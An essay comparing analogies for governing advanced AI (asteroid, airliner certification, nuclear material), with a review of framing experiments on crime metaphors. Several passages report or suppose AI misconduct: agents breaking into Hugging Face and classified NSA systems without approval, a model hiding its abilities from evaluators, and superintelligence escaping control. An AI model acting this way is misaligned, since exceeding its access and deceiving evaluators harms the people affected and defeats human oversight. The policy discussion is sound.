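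The two sets of policies overlap more than they seem to. In its letter of March 2023, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months, but it also asked governments to set up AI regulators and a system of auditing and certification. Certification is a kind of ban, since no airline may carry passengers in an airliner until the manufacturer has shown that the design is safe. The ban on superintelligence that the institute called for in October 2025 has much the same form, since it would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

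Aircraft regulation and Tegmark's proposal require permission at different steps. Boeing may build a prototype and fly it with test pilots before the FAA certifies the design, because a prototype can kill only a few people. Tegmark wants to stop AI companies from building the prototype. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether a superintelligent AI would become dangerous as soon as its makers train it or only when they release it.

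### A treaty, and the jet engines of 1920

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should ban the development of superintelligence at home and agree to stop it elsewhere.

Under Miotti's proposal, countries in the agreement would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence. Miotti thinks they could check compliance because advanced AI needs so much industrial infrastructure. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images.

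LeCun replied that this was like banning jet engines in 1920. Legislators in 1920 would not have known what to forbid. They might have banned harmless research on turbines, and the world would have lost cheap long-distance travel to avoid a danger that engineers later dealt with. Bans can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and no president ordered the agency to lift the ban until 2025, although engineers had been working on quieter designs for years.

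One answer to the comparison with jet engines in 1920 is that at least one AI company is spending billions on a technology that its own chief executive has warned might kill everyone, and no company was doing that with jet engines. Miotti points out that Sam Altman has called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity's survival and has called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. This won't persuade LeCun, who thinks that companies building on language models are on the wrong path, however ambitious they are.

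A ban on superintelligence would hold back systems that people want, even if nobody can build superintelligence itself. Governments can't inspect for superintelligence directly, so they would have to limit the large training runs that might lead to it, and those limits would also affect other systems.

The best answer is consistent with LeCun's view that superintelligence is years away. Building it today would probably take a huge and visible effort. As algorithms and chips improve, a smaller effort may be enough, and Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years. If so, governments might be able to enforce a ban only while many people still think it is premature, and it may be too late once somebody has a working design.

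I find this argument persuasive for starting to monitor early, but less so for an immediate ban. Governments could track advanced chips without forbidding anything, which would keep a ban possible while imposing a much smaller burden. LeCun also expects human-level AI to need a new kind of architecture. If that architecture needed few chips, inspectors counting chips would miss it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty in much more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) would limit the computation used in training, require AI chips to be tracked and their use inspected, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They believe this would technically be enough if governments adopted it today. They concede that new development methods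 could make it less effective and that the political will doesn't exist.

The asteroid comparison is a poor guide to how such a treaty would be enforced. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries could respond to a violator with sanctions and, if other methods failed, with narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. Unlike hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft, attacking a data centre means attacking a country, possibly one with nuclear weapons, so a treaty carries some risk of war. Someone who considers extinction nearly certain without a ban may accept that risk, but the choice is much harder for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%.

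Supporters of a treaty cite earlier agreements. The speaker in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* lists the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, but warns listeners not to conclude that a ban on superintelligence would be normal. The warning is justified. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, helped by the convention's lack of inspections. The Montreal Protocol worked well, but manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. Miotti cites the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weak evidence that treaties work, because the non-proliferation treaty took effect only in 1970 and fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint.

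A treaty has supporters with opposing politics. Miotti names Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among those who called for a prohibition in 2025. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have asked for binding limits, up to and including a ban. But legislatures have so far preferred milder measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills in American states had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

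The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a 2025 scenario in which AI development ends badly, suggests a compromise. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow research enough to delay it until 2040. This delay would suit someone who wants AI's benefits eventually and agrees with Russell that nobody knows how long the safety work will take. It would need much the same monitoring as a ban.

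### One aircraft, two policies

LeCun uses the jet engine to argue against early restrictions on AI, while in June 2026 Dario Amodei used the airliner to argue for binding ones. Both can find support in aviation's history, because engineers made aircraft safe and governments required them to demonstrate that safety.

The turbojet is a weak example to cite against regulation in general, because Congress made certification compulsory in 1926, four years before Whittle filed his patent, and American jet airliners have therefore needed a certificate from the start. But Congress wrote that law for aircraft that were already flying, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, so it isn't an example of regulating a machine that did not yet exist.

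Amodei agrees with LeCun that a law can come too early. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. At Anthropic, he says, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. The company therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He changed his mind in 2026, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. He and LeCun disagree about whether 2026 is too early.

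Amodei now wants qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model poses an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

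Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Its rules would apply to a developer only if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. A computer doing a trillion calculations a second would need about 300,000 years.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

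So a start-up that trained an equally capable model with less money would be exempt. The FAA, by contrast, has lighter rules for small aircraft but doesn't exempt large ones whose manufacturers have little money. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and says a threshold based on abilities may make sense later.

The FAA must approve an airliner before it enters service, but Anthropic's framework would not require a regulator's approval before each model release. A developer would instead test its models, publish the results and regularly let an independent evaluator examine them. A government agency could step in if, for example, the developer skipped a required evaluation or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic offers several versions of this power and suggests ways to limit it, such as barring the agency from acting on its own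 view of the risk or requiring it to go to court.

In October Politico published an even weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer.

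The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two batteries failed, although nobody had died. Under the draft's standard, the agency would have had to convince a judge that more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, were imminent. It might have managed this eventually, but a grounding is useful because a regulator can order one before it knows how bad the fault is.

Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other complaints. One reason for its caution about government power is that the Trump administration abruptly restricted two of its models in June. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic now worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. A power to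 block models is dangerous if officials want to use it to punish a company. Still, the FAA has a similar power over aircraft, and manufacturers can challenge its decisions in court afterwards.

### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objects to any such agency. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports his argument that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which won't adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. (The DMV is the state office where Americans get driving licences, and is notorious for its queues.)

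Sacks has a point about speed, since the FAA can take five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft and an AI model is out of date within one. But an agency would have few models to review. Suppose five companies each release a new frontier model every two months, or 30 models a year in total. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues took about four person-months to review one safety case. At that rate, ten people could review all 30 in a year. Testing the models as well would take more people, but a government could afford them. Models would wait long for review only if the agency had too few staff, as the FAA often does.

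Kahn answers the point about China by noting that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That doesn't help his case much, because labels don't slow the training of powerful models. He is more convincing when he observes that the United States won the Cold War with strict rules on nuclear material in place. Testing might also help American companies sell abroad. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the office of Sen. Gillibrand, a group of senators told the administration that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models.

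Sacks's more serious charge is regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". On this view, Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only a rich company can follow. Amodei replied that his company tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and spare the smaller ones, and the thresholds in its framework do work that way. But an exempt company can still build a dangerous model, so it is difficult to avoid both regulatory capture and gaps in safety.

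American aviation has had a bad case of something like regulatory capture in its economic rules, though not in its safety rules. From 1938 a separate body, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In forty years it admitted no new trunk airlines, the big interstate carriers. In 1978 Congress deregulated routes and fares but kept the FAA's safety rules, and flying kept getting safer. The lesson for AI is to keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about who may compete. That is harder when a single safety test costs a new company a large part of its budget.

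Anthropic plainly has an interest in the outcome, but no one can tell from that whether its proposals are good. A rule's wording is better evidence of its effects than its drafter's motives. In August Sacks said the proposals were too strict, and in October safety campaigners said they were too weak.

### What an AI regulator would still need

The FAA can compare a new airliner with decades of similar ones, but an AI regulator would start with very little. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a rival plan that OpenAI had published eight days before Anthropic's, and found that its most important requirements relied on methods that don't exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself, and no body of certified assessors to do the measuring. Anthropic's plan needs most of the same things, and Anthropic admits that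 a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.

OpenAI's plan would require evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and its developer could release it if they missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore check very little under this plan, whereas with Sacks's queue it would delay everybody. Congress would have to choose between these failures or hire enough staff to avoid both.

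Khan is most worried that Congress could override state laws before the new federal system works, leaving people without protection from either in the meantime. She also thinks government assessors might be quicker and more independent than private ones, because there are only about five frontier developers.

If private assessors do the testing, developers may choose the least demanding ones. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, made this criticism of Anthropic's draft bill, which let evaluators certify themselves and set no standards for their work. The bill also let developers pay evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Boeing likewise paid the staff who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Anthropic's June framework had better ideas, including a common fund to pay evaluators and random assignment in high-stakes cases. *The Path for Federal Frontier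 AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that private assessors might gradually take over the testing, but says that the government must always be able to act when they fail.

### Certifying countries instead of models

An airliner built in one country flies to many others, so each country needs some reason to trust the rest. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, sets common standards and audits how well each country's regulator enforces them. Only its member countries can punish violations. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO's standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023.

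In 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and many colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI. A new international organisation would certify countries, not companies or models, by checking that each had proper rules and enforced them. Member countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries the chips used to train AI. Each government would inspect its own companies, so companies would not need to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. The proposal leaves out military AI, probably because few governments would have agreed to include it.

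The threat of exclusion works well in aviation because an aircraft has to land somewhere. An AI agent can cross a border without permission, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anybody's approval. The system would also depend on whether other countries dared to exclude the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. It would give companies and governments a reason to follow the rules, but it would not physically stop anyone who ignored them.

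Independent national regulators can also protect their countries when the manufacturer's home regulator is slow to act. China and Europe grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA was still defending it. Countries that depend on American AI models have no such protection at present. Kahn mentions a report that the British government has been assessing the damage it would suffer if it lost access to them. Under a certification system, such countries would at least know what they had to do to keep that access.

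Amodei wants something similar to begin among democracies, which would share chips with one another, withhold them from adversaries and gradually admit other countries. Aviation provides a precedent, since the Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, more than twenty years after the organisation began work. But ICAO's history also suggests that such a body could develop slowly, since countries signed its founding treaty in 1944 and it did not begin compulsory safety audits of its members until 1999.

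### When would the aircraft comparison stop fitting?

Amodei says aircraft are the best analogy "at least at the current stage of the exponential", by which he means AI's rapid growth in ability. He thinks the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and threaten humanity instead of "just" public safety. Governments might then need more aggressive measures, which he does not spell out. In a footnote he gives the example of severe biological risks, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

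Unlike an aircraft, plutonium is dangerous even when nobody is using it, because somebody might steal it. Nuclear regulators therefore control who may make and hold the material, and the inspectors who enforce the non-proliferation treaty account for it by the kilogram. For AI, similar rules would cover who may train a powerful model and where they keep its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Weights would be harder to account for, because a thief could copy them and leave the original file untouched, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

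Some American officials have already treated AI models more like weapons than aircraft. Miotti reports that the general in charge of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of its classified systems within hours. In early June a presidential order set up voluntary reviews of new models and said that the section creating them did not authorise compulsory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the administration's actions a licensing system in all but name. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, reports that four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department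 for its legal authority and its criteria, whereas an aircraft manufacturer knows the criteria before it applies.

Amodei's plan has a problem with timing. He says that policymakers should not get ahead of themselves, and should write rules for today's dangers while preparing to respond faster to later ones. But he also says that Congress can take several years to act and that the later dangers may come soon. If he is right about both, legislators who wait for nuclear-style risks before drafting nuclear-style rules will be late. They could instead decide now what evidence would bring stricter rules into force. I would suggest five signs that rules modelled on aircraft were no longer enough:

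- **Models do serious damage before release.** Certification mainly protects people from aircraft in service. The incidents of 2026 happened during tests, so this has begun, though the damage was limited.
- **A developer can't find and shut down every copy of a model.** Regulators could test this with unannounced drills.
- **Independent evaluators keep underestimating the harm that models go on to do.** They would have to publish their predictions in advance, so that others could check them.
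- **Developers can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.** They would then have to show that it has no wish to cause one.
- **New models arrive before evaluators have finished with the last ones.** This could happen if AI takes over most of the work of building its successors.

These would show that checking a finished product before release no longer protected people enough, though not that extinction was likely. They could also come too late, since a model that hides its abilities from evaluators looks the same to them as one that lacks those abilities. That is a reason to set the thresholds low and accept some false alarms.

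OpenAI has already gone beyond aviation's usual methods. The FAA grounds aircraft, but it doesn't stop Boeing from designing new ones. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. OpenAI evidently thought controlling releases was not enough, although it chose the length of the pause itself.

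Even the nuclear comparison is incomplete, because plutonium doesn't try to escape. Strict control of who holds a model would help against thieves and terrorists, but Miotti points out that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives rather than be anyone's tool. Locks and inspections might not contain it, and the main remaining option would be to wait to build it until somebody knew how to control it, as Tegmark recommends.

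### What Congress is considering

In September 2025 two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed compulsory government testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that they would put it in the Department of Energy, which also looks after America's nuclear warheads. The main bills of 2026 use the Commerce Department instead. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three that were under discussion on 4 December:

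| Bill | Who evaluates the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and limit how fast developers increase their abilities |

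The MONITOR Act is the closest to aircraft certification, because a developer could not release a model without approval. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official would have had 180 days to write rules, including those for licensing evaluators. The bill would have let the government suspend models that a company used only internally, according to the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July version would also have stopped states from passing certain AI laws. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

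The SAFE AI Act has elements of both comparisons. One of its sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, which is the principle behind certification (quoted by the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But the government would also test models before companies used them internally, not only before release, and it could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No aviation regulator has a similar power over aircraft design, and this power is much closer to what Tegmark and Miotti want.

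Congress has passed none of these bills. For now, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If the SAFE AI Act became law, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. By then, frontier developers would probably have released several new generations of models.

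## Do comparisons like these change what people decide?

Psychologists' experiments on subjects other than AI, such as crime and elections, suggest that a comparison can change which policies people prefer, but usually by only a few percentage points. Yet people who argue about AI often choose their comparisons as if a good one could win over the public.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

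Thibodeau and Boroditsky sorted the students' answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Among students who read that crime was a beast, 74% of answers favoured enforcement, compared with 56% among those who read that it was a virus. Most students said the report's statistics had influenced them most, and only 3% named the metaphor. The researchers concluded that metaphors influence people without their noticing. But the 18-point gap could mean that the metaphor changed fewer than one answer in five, so most of the students who credited the statistics may have been right.

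Four online experiments followed. When only one word differed, so that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city, the gap was similar, at 71% to 54%. It disappeared when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In another version, participants chose which of four issues to investigate. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose police or prisons, but putting the metaphor in the last sentence made no difference to their choices. The researchers inferred that a metaphor works by shaping how people read what comes after it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they reported that the metaphor also affected people who chose from a list of possible measures.

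### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers objected in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) that the original experiments had no neutral version of the report, and added one that called crime "a problem". They also noticed that phrases later in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", fitted both a beast and a virus and might be reinforcing the metaphor, so they wrote another version without those phrases.

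The researchers ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and the metaphor had no detectable effect in any of them. The first three had about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. Participants ranked five measures, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement. The average was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version. Reading about crime at all had a much larger effect. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before people read the report to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version they read.

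Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the problem was one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes. People who rated the measures in 2011 had considered these programmes closer to enforcement, but raters in 2014 considered them closer to reform. The researchers reclassified the measure and combined data from the largest of the 2014 experiments with data from a new experiment of their own. After this change, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the virus group, whereas the old classification had given a combined effect in the opposite direction. The new ratings are a reason to reclassify the measure, but a result is weak evidence if its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

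The researchers had better evidence from a second new experiment, which left out neighbourhood watch and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols won 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group, less than half the original gap. In 2011 the researchers had reported that metaphors divided people more than party politics did. This time 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

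In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the first experiment in German with 115 participants and called the result a successful replication. That description is generous, because the effect was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass. The effect was no longer significant when they counted mixed answers as the original researchers had.

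### How large is the effect?

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a metaphorical message about politics with a literal one. Researchers measure such effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A *d* of 0.2 or less counts as small. The last column below gives each result as a rough shift in opinion, assuming that people's views follow a bell curve and that half would have supported the policy anyway.

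| Type of metaphor | Cohen's *d* | Support, if it would otherwise be 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words, such as describing politics as a "battle" | 0.04 | about 52% |
| Metaphorical concepts, such as covering an election as a contest | 0.22 | about 59% |
| Both types together | 0.11 | about 54% |

The result for concepts may be too high, because a news story about who is winning an election differs from one about the candidates' policies in its information as well as its concepts. For topics in science and education, which presumably include AI, concepts had an effect of only 0.11. Brugman and colleagues found no significant effect on what people intended to do, such as whether to vote. They also found some signs that researchers had left studies with weak results unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller.

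However, two rival metaphors can shift opinion in opposite directions. If the asteroid comparison raised support for a pause in AI development from 50% to 54% and the aircraft comparison lowered it to 46%, support would differ by eight points between the two groups of readers, which is enough to decide a close vote.

*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review co-written by Thibodeau, reports that metaphors are more effective when they come early, draw on something familiar and continue through the whole message. In one experiment, people read a description of deadlock in Congress as either a battle or theatre, then chose between two remedies. The remedy that suited the metaphor had a 7.8-point advantage, which rose to 13.4 points when the wording of the remedies continued the metaphor. Strong images can backfire. When an anti-immigration message described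 immigrants as a swarming plague, its readers became more favourable to immigration.

Tegmark's essay meets most of these conditions, since it introduces the asteroid at the start and returns to it throughout. LeCun usually mentions jets only briefly, often in answer to a question about danger, when his audience already has a different picture in mind. If the findings about crime apply to AI, the asteroid comparison probably influences each person who encounters it more than the jet comparison does. But participants in these experiments usually read one message and answer within minutes, while people who follow the debate about AI hear both comparisons many times.

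### Experiments on AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing AI to an asteroid, an aircraft or a nuclear weapon changes the policies people support, though researchers have tested other ways of describing AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views before and after reading a packet about an AI system. Some packets described the system in human terms and others in plain ones. A further group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI, to check that a single reading session could change people's views enough to be detected. Articles like these may persuade people through the facts they report, so they can't show what a comparison adds.

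Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In three experiments published in 2025, they showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence against the distraction claim, at least over the few minutes an experiment lasts.

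A test of the asteroid and aircraft comparisons would need at least three groups. All of them would read the same short article, including an estimated 10% chance of extinction, but one version would add the asteroid, another would add the airliner, and the third would have no comparison. Participants would then say whether they supported a pause, compulsory testing or no new rules. Keeping the estimate the same would separate the effect of the comparison from that of the number. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in support from 50% to 54%, the researchers would need about 2,400 people in each group.

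They would also have to find out what people infer from each analogy. Before their first experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast, and the answers were nearly unanimous. People would probably also agree on how to deal with an asteroid. An airliner might remind one reader of skilled engineers and another of inspectors who can ground it, so the comparison could move people in opposite directions and show no effect on average.

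### What officials and scholars do with comparisons

Officials have more time and better advice than people in a psychology experiment, but they also reason by comparison. In 1928 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether police needed a warrant to tap a telephone. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the wires were no more part of a suspect's house than the highways beside them. The court ruled five to four that no warrant was needed, and did not abandon that reasoning until 1967. As with any historical example, it is hard to tell whether the comparison led to the ruling or Taft used it to justify a conclusion he had already reached.

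Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, examined how comparisons influence decisions about newer technology in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*. He collected 55 analogies for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites several of them, including the invention of fire, first contact with aliens and climate change. Maas argues that comparisons can affect policy at several stages, from how engineers develop a technology to how judges apply existing law to it, and he warns policymakers not to adopt them unexamined. His review shows how a comparison could influence policy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

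Hatz examined 43 works that use the history of nuclear technology to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that scholars use the comparison in three ways that don't require a close resemblance, in response to critics who often say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for it to be useful.

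Analogies give people concepts they can adapt. Mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it, inspired a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. One group of researchers combined models of arms races and patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

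Nuclear history also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI is unlikely to look fair to its rivals. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies infiltrated even the atomic bomb project. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and they would have little time.

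The third use is to make bold proposals respectable. If governments once seriously discussed giving up control of nuclear technology, people can discuss something similar for AI without sounding absurd. This may be a good way to start a discussion, but it isn't evidence that the proposal would work, and the nuclear proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed.

Hatz makes a good case that a comparison can be useful even where it breaks down. But the review includes only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most of their authors presumably already found the comparison useful. The review also doesn't test whether those recommendations are better than ones somebody could have reached without thinking about nuclear weapons.

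### Should people stop using analogies?

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argued in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) that people rely on analogies far too much. He accepts that analogies help to explain ideas, but objects to people treating them as arguments. He also argues that a vivid analogy gives the impression that someone has a credible model of how AI will behave, when nobody does.

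Comparing AI to an alien species gives no evidence about what training does to a model's goals, which researchers can study directly. Aliens' minds would have formed somewhere else, whereas developers train language models on human writing. Someone who expects AI to be friendly could instead compare it to dogs, which people bred from wolves, but that comparison isn't evidence about a model's goals either.

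Barnett is right that direct evidence is better where it exists. But nobody can study a superintelligent system yet, and experiments on today's models are relevant only if those models resemble it in the right ways. People also make comparisons without encouragement. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked members of the public for their own metaphors for AI, because these can reveal views that people find hard to put into words. If campaigners and scientists gave up analogies, everyone else would still picture AI in some way that nobody had checked.

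A more practical remedy is to say which features of the source also apply to the target and which do not. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to nuclear technology because both could do irreversible damage. He adds that fission needs rare materials, while an AI model spreads easily once somebody releases its weights, so he doubts that treaties like those for nuclear arms could keep up.

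The comparison between AI chips and uranium, which Hatz also discusses, shows how this helps. Both are physical things a developer needs, and only a few suppliers can provide the most advanced chips, so governments could try to control AI by controlling chips. But chips aren't radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to detect. And once a developer has trained a model, someone can copy its weights without the chips that trained it. Export controls on chips might delay a country that wants to train its own model, but they would do much less to stop someone from stealing one. Somebody who said only that "chips are the new uranium" could easily miss this limit.

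Spelling out the features in this way makes a comparison easier to criticise but may not stop the image from influencing people. In the experiments on crime, people who couldn't remember whether they had read "beast" or "virus" were influenced about as much as those who could.
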